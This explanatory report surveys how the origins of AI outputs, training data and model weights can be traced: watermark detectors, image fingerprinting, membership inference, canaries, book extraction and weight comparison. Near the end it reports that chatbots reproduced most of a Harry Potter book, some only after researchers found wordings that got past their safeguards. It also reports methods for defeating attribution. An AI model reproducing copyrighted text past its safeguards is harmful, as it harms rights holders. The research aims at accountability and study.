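Other companies have begun to use SynthID. NVIDIA signed on in 2025, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in May 2026 that OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs would follow, as The National (2026) reported. OpenAI combines SynthID with Content Credentials, according to InfoQ (2026). These signed records can hold far more detail about a file's history than the watermark can.

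### Who may use the detectors

Google opened its image, video and audio detector in stages. In May 2025 it announced a web portal, SynthID Detector, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. In November 2025 it let all users of the Gemini app check pictures for Google's mark (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). The portal became public on 7 October 2026. It is free but requires a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, according to Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available*.

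At its public launch, the portal covered content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple due to join. The portal asks users for the best-quality copy they have and warns that it isn't a general AI detector. In Google's demonstration, a sample video was labelled as made or edited by Google AI. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* notes that a retouched photograph and a wholly generated one might therefore get the same label. For video and audio, the portal also shows which segments carry the mark, according to Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026). That would help a newsroom find a generated soundtrack or scene within a longer recording, if the generator used SynthID.

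Google has accepted the risk that attackers will test their methods on its detector for images, video and audio. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how many files each person checks. Google's public portal does not check text.

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers* quotes the company as citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

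OpenAI had similar concerns two years earlier. It had built a text watermark by 2024 but held it back, The Decoder (2024) reported. The company considered the mark easy to circumvent and worried that it could unfairly affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing.

Under these arrangements, someone with an unattributed text has to find an organisation with access and ask it to check for each company's mark separately. An author who disputes the result can't repeat the test without similar access.

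Fairoze and colleagues (2025) propose a text watermark that anyone could check, because the developer would embed in the text the same kind of public-key signature that protects a signed file record. Nobody would need to send the developer a confidential document or trust its claims about its own model. False positives should practically never occur. But editing the text could destroy the signature in cases where a statistical watermark would still be detectable.

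## Can an unmarked image be traced to the generator that made it?

Many generated images never had a watermark or signed record, for instance because the user of an open-weight model skipped the marking step. An investigator then has only the pixels, which may still contain unintended traces of how a model produced them.

Detection is determining whether an AI model made an image, and attribution is determining which model made it. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) explain in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* that the two need different evidence. Detection relies on features that generated images share and photographs lack, while attribution relies on features that stay the same across one generator's images and differ from those of other generators.

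Gowal and colleagues, who built Google DeepMind's image watermark, argue that even a perfect detector of AI content would usually leave a picture's exact origin unknown. They also consider detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and they expect better generators to make the problem harder. The argument for forensic methods is that a watermark requires control over the generator. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* that watermarking can't trace pictures from existing models whose developers never built in a mark.

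### From camera noise to generator fingerprints

The idea of a natural fingerprint comes from camera forensics. Small manufacturing defects make some pixels on a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others, which leaves a stable pattern in every picture the camera takes. To estimate the pattern, an examiner filters out the visible content of many pictures from the same camera and averages the remaining noise. Any leftover traces of the scenes differ from picture to picture and largely cancel out, while the sensor's pattern remains. The examiner then measures how strongly this average correlates with the noise in a disputed picture.

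In 2019 Marra and colleagues found that GANs (generative adversarial networks, then the leading type of image generator) also leave distinctive fingerprints, according to *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026). *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how an investigator could compute a fingerprint for each GAN and compare it with the noise in a disputed picture. Also in 2019, another group trained a neural network to learn the fingerprints from examples and reported up to 98% accuracy on generated faces.

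Every copy of a model leaves much the same traces in its images, unlike a camera sensor, whose pattern is unique to one camera. The traces can therefore identify the software at best, and thousands of people may have run it.

### What a generator leaves in a picture

Most current generators first work on a small internal grid and then enlarge it. Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model, turns a grid of 128 by 128 positions into a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The network that enlarges the grid applies the same filters at every position, so any small irregularity they introduce can recur at regular intervals. Viewers don't notice this repetition, but a Fourier transform, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns, can show it as peaks at particular frequencies.

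Generated pictures can also have an unusual balance between coarse and fine detail (low and high frequencies). *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) reviews several methods that measure this balance, including one that separated GAN pictures from photographs almost perfectly on two standard collections. However, JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, and in tests it reduced the accuracy of another frequency method by 10–20%.

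A third approach tests whether a particular generator made the picture. The generator enlarges its internal grid into a picture using the decoder of an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into the grid. The investigator runs the disputed picture through the candidate's encoder and decoder and measures how much it changes. A picture that came from this decoder should change less than one that didn't. But the change also depends on the subject, because any autoencoder alters a clear sky much less than a crowd.

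AEDR, an earlier method from several of the same researchers as Wang's, reduces this problem by running the picture through twice and comparing the two changes. Wang and colleagues make the comparison separately for 16 frequency bands in each of the three colour channels:

*z* = log(energy of the first change) − log(energy of the second change)

This gives 48 numbers, which investigators compare with the numbers for reference pictures from the candidate generator. If a filter has multiplied both energies in a band by the same factor, the factor cancels out. The method needs the candidate's autoencoder, which investigators can download for an open model but not for most commercial services.

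A neural network can instead learn the traces from labelled pictures, without access to any generator. Livne and colleagues cut each picture into 64-by-64-pixel squares, have a small network score every square for each known generator, and average the scores. To find out what the network had learned, they took the fine detail from one generator's pictures and added it to real photographs. As they strengthened this detail, the network increasingly attributed the photographs to that generator. Scrambling the detail in small blocks weakened the effect but didn't remove it, so the network was mainly responding to local texture.

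### Choosing among known generators

In closed-set attribution, the tester assumes that a picture came from one of a fixed list of generators and picks the best match. Livne and colleagues evaluated their network on two collections, training it on 750 pictures per generator and testing it on 400 others. It identified the right generator for 98.9% of the test pictures from DRAGON, which covers 25 generators, and 95.0% of those from OpenFake, which covers 27, including commercial ones. The best of four rival methods scored 62.0% on DRAGON and 57.3% on OpenFake.

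Each generator made its DRAGON pictures with one fixed configuration. Users can change the number of generation steps, the numerical precision and other settings, and Livne and colleagues can't tell how much of the fingerprint comes from these settings. The OpenFake pictures are a better guide to ordinary use because other people had made them with varied prompts and settings.

A closed-set classifier assigns every image to one of the classes on its list. If the list contains only generators, it attributes even a real photograph to one of them, so the investigator first has to establish that the picture is synthetic.

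### When the right generator may not be on the list

Open-set attribution also allows the answer "none of these". *Face-trace* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the classifier scores each picture and rejects it as unknown if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) makes clear that a rejection doesn't identify the unfamiliar generator.

Livne and colleagues trained their network on 17 of the OpenFake generators, kept the other 10 for testing, and repeated this with five random selections. It identified 95.8% of pictures from known generators correctly. They then set the threshold so that it would accept 95% of those pictures and checked how often it rejected pictures from generators it had never seen:

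| Unseen generator | Pictures rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% |
| Four fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL | 8–37% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

At this setting, the network would wrongly attribute about 97 of every 100 DALL·E 3 pictures to one of the 17 generators it knew. The Midjourney 6 result has an obvious explanation, because Midjourney 7 was among the known generators in that test. The same explanation can't apply to DALL·E 3, because the collection contains no other version of DALL·E. Each figure comes from only one to three of the five selections, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they vary so widely that an average rejection rate would be a poor guide to any particular generator.

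Investigators can add a generator to an existing attribution network once they have labelled pictures from it. Livne and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their network, which took about two minutes. It then recognised ten new generators 85.1% of the time, while accuracy on the original 17 fell to 93.3%. Even without labels, they could use the network's features to group pictures from unseen sources, and nearly every group consisted mainly of one generator's pictures. Such grouping could help show that several anonymous pictures came from the same generator.

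### Variants of one open model

Images from open models are especially hard to trace because people build so many versions of these models. A user can fine-tune a model or load an adapter alongside it, which is a small file of extra weights that adds, for example, a drawing style or a particular face. Fine-tuning and adapters usually leave the autoencoder unchanged, so a reconstruction test sends the image through the same encoder and decoder whichever variant the investigator suspects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish models that share an autoencoder.

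A trained classifier can do better if it has examples of each variant. About ten of the DRAGON generators use Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder, but Livne and colleagues' network could still tell most of their pictures apart. About 85% of its mistakes were between models in the same family or between neighbouring early versions of Stable Diffusion. But no investigator could collect examples of every variant, because model-sharing platforms host hundreds of thousands of them, more arrive every day, and users can combine adapters at different strengths.

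Tracing an image to a family of generators is more realistic than tracing it to a specific one, although a family resemblance may come from a single shared component. When Livne and colleagues grouped generators by their fingerprints, HiDream fell among the Flux models because it reuses the Flux autoencoder. Flux 1.1 Pro fell outside that group despite its name.

### After compression, resizing and reposting

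Wang and colleagues tested seven open generators, including four Stable Diffusion models, with 500 test pictures from each source. Their score is the probability that a random picture from the candidate generator ranks above a random picture from elsewhere, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares AEDR with their own method when it has reference pictures from all the alternatives.

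| Alteration | AEDR | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Resizing to 7/8 of width and height | 0.602 | 0.989 |
| Resizing to 5/8 | 0.522 | 0.900 |
| Cropping to 5/8 | 0.509 | 0.754 |

AEDR was almost perfect on unaltered images but close to chance after they were slightly shrunk. The newer method handled altered images much better, partly because its reference images included compressed and resized copies. They included no cropped copies, and the method's performance fell most on cropped images.

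The researchers tested their method by having it choose among seven generators, which always included the right one. It was correct for 99.8% of untouched pictures and 87.2% of those they had sent through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook. Pictures shared several times may be harder to trace, since the separation score averaged 0.984 after one alteration, 0.863 after two and 0.643 after three.

Livne and colleagues also trained a version of their network on compressed, blurred and resized pictures. Its accuracy on clean pictures was less than one percentage point lower, and it relied on coarser patterns. When they removed the finer half of the frequency range, the original network's accuracy fell to 13.8%, while the new version still reached 83.3%.

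### Detectors on pictures that circulated online

Tests on pictures from real platforms give less encouraging results, even for the simpler question of whether a picture is synthetic. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou and Papadopoulou (2025) collected real and generated pictures from major social media platforms and found that detectors with excellent results on controlled collections performed poorly on these pictures. The generated pictures came from accounts and communities that openly share such work.

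For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pictures that had circulated with claims about public events. They searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, and accepted a picture as AI-generated or edited only if they had evidence about that particular picture, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The collection has 600 such pictures and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

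Ten detectors designed to find visual traces caught an average of 27.6% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. At those rates, on a platform where 2% of pictures are generated, about 95% of the flags would be wrong. One detector had averaged 95.0% accuracy on eight older collections, with real and generated pictures weighted equally, but scored 60.6% on the new collection. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because all ten detectors also became worse at ranking AI pictures above photographs.

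General-purpose AI models that accept pictures did better. Eight of them caught an average of 51.9% of the AI pictures and flagged 5.6% of the photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall result, catching 60.0% and flagging 1.6%. But some of this success came from what surrounded the picture. In 12 posts, cropping to the picture itself removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible Sora watermark, and the text of the claim, and the share these models caught fell by 45 percentage points. Some of the pictures may also have been in their training data.

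Small edits were especially hard to detect. One photograph, used as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared, had been edited to remove two parked vehicles that were in the way. None of the 24 systems in the study both accepted the original as real and flagged the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both versions as real. The study covers only fakes that were already documented, so it can't show how often detectors miss fakes that nobody has exposed.

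### Deliberate removal and false attribution

Yao and Juarez tested 14 fingerprinting methods against deliberate attempts to defeat attribution, using images of faces from 12 generators. The attackers knew everything about the method, part of it or nothing. Those with full knowledge often removed the fingerprint in more than 80% of attempts, and those with no knowledge succeeded in more than half. No method was both accurate and resistant to every kind of attack.

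Making a picture appear to come from a chosen generator was harder, but half of the generators were vulnerable to it, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*. An investigator could then blame a company for a harmful picture that its system never made. The study also found that ordinary compression, resizing or blurring damaged the fingerprints in several cases.

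Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves that the statistical difference remaining between two sources' images after editing limits how well any test using only the image can tell them apart. Keeping the test private does not raise that limit.

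## Can anyone find out what data a model was trained on?

Developers can declare what data a model was trained on, but few do. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, gives every model card a field for training datasets. Only 7.1% of its models use the field, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Models with some following are better documented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined about 152,000 models that had at least one "like" from a user or were ancestors of a model that did. It connected 39,942 of these, or 26%, to a dataset named on the model's own card or an ancestor's. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names on the cards couldn't be matched to an actual dataset.

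### What dataset audits have found

Even a dataset named in a model card has its own history. Researchers may have scraped its text from websites, a second team may have added questions and answers, and a third may have bundled it with hundreds of other datasets and uploaded the bundle under a new licence. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that includes AI researchers and lawyers, traces these histories by hand.

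Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) covered 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning in their first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the dataset's entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a research catalogue. Between 69% and 72% of the entries gave no licence. After the researchers traced the datasets through papers and repositories, only 31% still had none.

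Mahari and colleagues judged that 432 of the datasets allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and showed no licence for another 217. They suspect that uploaders often mistook the accompanying software's licence for the data's.

In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets. They also examined the terms of the websites and AI models that had supplied the material. They measured text in tokens, and speech and video in hours.

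| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Share of all material in those datasets | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Share of all material with a non-commercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

Many of the restrictions on text come from OpenAI and other companies whose terms forbid using their models' output to build competing models. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, which doesn't allow outsiders to crawl its site. The last row may overstate the problem, because a whole dataset seems to count as restricted if even one of its sources is. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether a court would enforce such terms against someone who only downloaded the dataset.

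A dataset can spread widely under the wrong licence. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse a work. The books' rights holders had not given that permission. Jewitt and colleagues name Meta's LLaMA, BloombergGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the models trained on Books3. In 2023 a Danish rights holders' group forced the dataset's withdrawal.

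Audits like these establish what a public dataset contains and on what terms. They can't establish whether a particular company used it.

### Searching a public training corpus

A few developers publish the training data itself. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo language models, which allowed Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) to build *OLMoTrace*, a tool that compares a model's answer with all of its training data. For one OLMo model, that data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

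The search is fast because the developers sort the data in advance. They treat every position in the data as the start of a text and sort these texts like the entries in a dictionary. To check a phrase from an answer, the software finds where the phrase would fall in this order. One of the entries next to that place shares the longest opening with the phrase. A single look-up therefore finds the longest match starting at a given token, and the software repeats this for every token in the answer.

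OLMoTrace then discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those with the rarest words. In a test on 98 conversations, answers averaged 458 tokens and the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer. For an answer of that length, OLMoTrace keeps 23 passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page.

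A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model's answer came from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes or citations.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compares OLMoTrace with a rival method on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. It did much worse on fragments of more than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match and the short pieces that remained also occurred in many other documents.

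### Judging from the model's predictions

The novelist who suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her books has no corpus to search. She can only test how the model responds to her text. Most membership inference tests start from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a passage:

loss = −(sum of ln *p* for each token) / (number of tokens)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a phrase of four tokens from her published novel gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. Its loss is 0.48. A similar phrase from an unpublished manuscript gets 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, so its loss is 1.28. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it was trained on, so she would expect this difference if the company had used the novel.

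The simplest test classifies every text with a loss below some threshold, such as 1, as training data. However, a cliché has a low loss in any competent model. Better tests therefore compare a passage's loss with its losses in models trained on it and in models trained without it. Researchers can measure these losses in small models that they train themselves.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership inference test can support an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. A novelist who accuses a developer of training on her novel has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had left it out. To measure this false positive rate, someone would have to train many versions of the model in the same way on the same data minus her novel, and count how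 often they still gave the novel a low loss. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and training the models would be too expensive even if they did.

Researchers usually test other texts instead of other models. They collect texts that can't have been in the training data and count how many the test wrongly flags. But the accuser needs to know how often the test would wrongly flag one particular text across many models that weren't trained on it, and an error rate for many texts on a single model doesn't measure that.

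Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Suppose half of all models trained without the novel gave it a low loss, while every other unused text always got a high one. A check on the other texts would find no false positives, yet the test would have a 50% chance of wrongly flagging the novel.

### Comparison texts from the wrong date

The comparison texts may also differ from the suspected ones in ways unrelated to training. A newspaper that suspects a company of using its 2022 articles might compare them with articles published after the model's cutoff date, when the company stopped collecting data. The later articles can't have been in the training data, but they also mention later events, people and products. A model trained on other text from 2022 would predict the older articles more accurately, even if the company had never used the newspaper's articles.

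This problem has undermined much of the earlier research. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies which found that, in standard test collections, the supposed training texts were easy to tell from the comparison texts for reasons unrelated to training. When researchers removed these differences, existing membership tests largely stopped working.

Comparing texts published closer together in time reduces the bias. For the open model OpenLLaMA, Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from the month before its cutoff with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers could no longer separate the two groups. But this helps only owners who published something in the month before the cutoff. The developer may also have downloaded the papers a year earlier, in which case the training data would include older papers from the same source but none of the suspected ones. Those older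 papers are also the most likely to leave a trace, because other websites have had time to copy them.

### Stronger attacks and a possible defence

Later work has improved the tests without removing the main objection. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to learn how a model's loss on a text differs depending on whether it was trained on that text. Even so, under realistic conditions the probability that a random training text ranked above a random unused one stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Decisions about individual texts were often unstable. The target models had up to a billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. The experiment also required control of the training data, which an outside accuser does not have.

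A developer might also try to refute a correct finding that its model was trained on a particular example. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how the developer could do this by forging a training log. Each training step uses a small batch of examples to change the model's weights slightly. The developer looks for batches that don't contain the disputed example but would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and enters these in the log instead. An investigator who repeats the logged steps gets almost the same weights and has no reason to think the disputed example was used.

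The forgery worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It failed for unusual examples, which have no close substitutes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small image collections, so the experiment doesn't show that the developer of a large language model could do the same.

### Pooling many texts

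Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. As Maini and colleagues proposed, a newspaper might compare the model's loss on thousands of published articles with its loss on unpublished earlier drafts. If the published versions were consistently easier to predict, the model's developer would probably have trained on them. The newspaper must have kept suitable drafts, never released them, and be able to show that they are as good as the published versions, since polished writing may be more predictable.

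Zhang and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still predict the real text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the data would contain encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require a second model trained on an internet where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

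The same objection applies to summaries, a simpler kind of evidence. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have produced the summaries from Wikipedia and other pages about the books.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for owners who have no drafts. It trains a text generator on the owner's material, uses the output for comparison and corrects for the remaining differences between human and machine writing. In the paper's experiments, this identified training sets with few false positives. As with drafts, though, nobody on the web has discussed the generated passages, so the Harry Potter objection still applies.

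### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues do accept some evidence that a model was trained on particular data. A data owner can plant random canaries in the data, watermark it, or extract long passages from the finished model. Canaries and watermarks have to be added before the data is published.

Suppose a news site generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of an article, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. After an AI company releases a model, the site measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and finds that the published string has the lowest loss.

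If the company didn't train on the article, nothing connects the model to the draw. The model may favour some strings over others, but the site was equally likely to have drawn any of them. The chance that it drew the model's favourite was therefore 1 in 1,000, so p = 1/1,000. If the published string had come seventh, the p-value would have been 7/1,000:

p = (rank of the published string) / (number of strings on the list)

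Because the randomness comes from the owner's draw, nobody has to retrain the model, and it makes no difference what else is in the training data. A longer list of possible draws allows a stronger result. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random nine-digit number for each article, which gives a billion possibilities. The owner can estimate the drawn number's rank by comparing it with a random sample of the others.

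The site needs to fix the list in advance and be able to prove that it did, because otherwise it could choose 999 unlikely strings after seeing the model. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it, as people did about Harry Potter. A good result then shows that the company trained on the article or on a copy that included the string.

A poor result shows much less, because software that cleans training data may delete hidden text, and a model may not memorise a string that appears only once. The owner also needs the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. The novelist can't add a canary to books that readers bought years ago.

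### The order of benchmark questions

The order of the questions in a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, can work like a canary. Developers may accidentally train on a benchmark when they collect data from the web, which inflates the model's score. The questions can usually come in any order, so if the benchmark's creators shuffled them before publishing the file, a model that was never exposed to it should not systematically favour the published order.

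*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model gives to a test set file in its published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled versions. The p-value is based on how many shuffled versions get a higher probability than the published one, as with the shuffled ancestry labels in the Nemotron study.

With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/100, and very small values would take billions of shuffles. So the researchers also split the file into 50 sections. For each section, they take the log probability of the published order and subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions. They then test whether the average of these 50 differences is above zero.

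To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, most of them with about 1,000 questions. Some benchmarks appeared once in the training data and others up to 100 times. The test failed to detect the three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all those that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or smaller. In a further experiment, detection started to become reliable at around four copies.

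The researchers also applied the test to public models of the time. They ran 35 comparisons across seven benchmarks and five models, including a control trained only on medical papers. The only striking result was p = 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the science benchmark ARC-Easy. That is just below the threshold of about 0.0014 set by a strict correction for running 35 tests, so Oren and colleagues treat it as borderline. On an eighth benchmark, MMLU, they found mild signs of contamination in Llama 2 and Mistral, but they had to exclude some MMLU files because the questions probably had a natural order.

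Benchmark authors can make the test more reliable by shuffling their questions before release and saying that they did. The tester needs log probabilities from the model. The test would miss a developer that shuffled or rephrased the questions before training, or one that trained only on the sources the questions came from.

### Watermarked training data

A data owner can also spread a random signal through a whole text. For this, the owner can use the watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed for model output, which uses a secret key to favour some words over others. A model trained on enough watermarked text begins to favour the same words in its own writing. The owner can then apply the watermark's usual test, which counts the favoured words, to the model's output.

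Zhang and colleagues cite research in which this method worked when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. In a collection as large as OLMo's, 5% would be about 230 billion tokens. The method therefore seems better suited to someone whose texts make up much of a small fine-tuning set than to a single novelist. The novelist would also have to let software choose some of her words.

### Recovering the text from the model

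For books already on sale, the most convincing evidence is the text itself. In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage, or another short prompt, and checks whether the output reproduces the rest word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a coincidence as roughly:

false positive rate ≈ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

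If a passage is 50 tokens long and each token has two equally plausible choices, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible continuations. A model that wasn't trained on the passage would have about a one in a trillion chance of reproducing it, even after 1,000 prompts. Real continuations aren't equally likely and nobody can count them exactly, but for a long, unpredictable passage, the chance of a coincidental match is so small that this hardly matters. The tester has to avoid passages that anyone could continue, such as a list of consecutive numbers, and prompts that contain the answer.

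The New York Times used evidence of this kind when it sued OpenAI. When ChatGPT was given the opening of a Times article on Russian bounties in Afghanistan, it continued with the article's actual words. A short passage may have reached the model through a quotation on another website, but this becomes less plausible as the recovered text gets longer.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers recovered large parts of books from models. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) used access to the weights to calculate the probability that a model would continue a passage with exactly the right 50 tokens, without having to generate text repeatedly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. The models had memorised little of most other books, so a failed extraction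 is almost no evidence that a book was absent from the training data.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried the same with commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against reproducing books, in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They gave each model the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book in long, nearly exact blocks from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers had found wordings that got past their safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%. These figures don't rank the models by how much they had memorised, because the settings differed from model to model and some of the differences may also reflect the strength of the safeguards.

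### Training evidence in court

Two European courts ruled on AI training within a week of each other in November 2025, and neither decision depended on a membership test. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency accused Stability of training its Stable Diffusion model on Getty's photographs. Stability accepted that some of them were in the training data, and early versions of the model sometimes produced pictures with a distorted copy of Getty's visible watermark.

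The imitation watermarks helped Getty win a limited finding of trade mark infringement, but it did not win its main case. It dropped the claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The High Court in London rejected its remaining copyright claim, ruling that the model's weights don't store copies of the photographs. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point.

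The Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion about weights in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex, which is the reasoning behind extraction tests. It concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies of them. The judgment could still be appealed when the court announced it.

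In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on the books in question was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Jewitt and colleagues report that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Extraction can show that a model has memorised a novel, but the output would be the same whether the developer had bought the book or downloaded it from a pirate library. A court needs the developer's own records to find out which happened.

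## Can a model's weights show which model it descends from?

A developer can publish a model's weights without releasing its training data. If the developer built the model from someone else's, its weights usually stay measurably close to the original's, and anyone who downloads both models can compare them.

### Why related models have similar weights

Before pre-training, a developer sets a new network's weights to random numbers. Training adjusts them step by step, so the finished weights depend on the random starting point as well as on the data. Fine-tuning starts from weights that are already trained and usually changes them only a little. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) cites research in which models fine-tuned from one starting point stayed close to it. Models with different random starts end up far apart, even if they learn from the same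 data.

To measure how close two models are, Horwitz and colleagues compare the weights at the same positions in each. For each layer, they take the square root of the sum of the squared differences, then average the results across layers. In a family of 21 models, the distance between two models correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the number of parent-child links separating them.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why a model's random starting weights leave such a lasting trace. Many different arrangements of the same weights give identical answers. Training changes the weights to reduce errors, and switching to an equivalent arrangement does not reduce them, so the model tends to keep the arrangement it started with. This argument is exact only for some training algorithms. Under AdamW, a widely used algorithm,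 the arrangement could drift, but Zhang and Goldstein still found strong traces in models that developers had trained with it on trillions of further tokens.

Shared training data doesn't seem to have the same effect. For *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models with the same design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They applied four tests at four stages of training. The 16 results ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce for unrelated models. But the researchers stopped training at 18 billion tokens, a small part of a full training run.

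### The same network in a different order

Comparing weights position by position works only if the same position does the same job in both models. A network with one input, *x*, and two hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) shows how this can fail:

first unit = max(0, 2*x*)

second unit = max(0, −*x*)

output = 3 × first unit + 5 × second unit

An input of 1 gives an output of 6, and an input of −1 gives 5. Suppose someone swaps the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them. The output stays the same for every input, but the weights in the file are now in the order (−1, 2, 5, 3) instead of (2, −1, 3, 5). The distance between the two lists is √(3² + 3² + 2² + 2²), or about 5.1. A fine-tuned copy in which every weight had moved by 0.1 would be only 0.2 away. Comparing the weights directly therefore makes a perfect copy look much less similar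 than an altered one.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 hidden units in each of its feed-forward layers, which make up much of the network. Someone who wanted to hide that their model was a copy could shuffle the units within each layer without affecting the model's performance.

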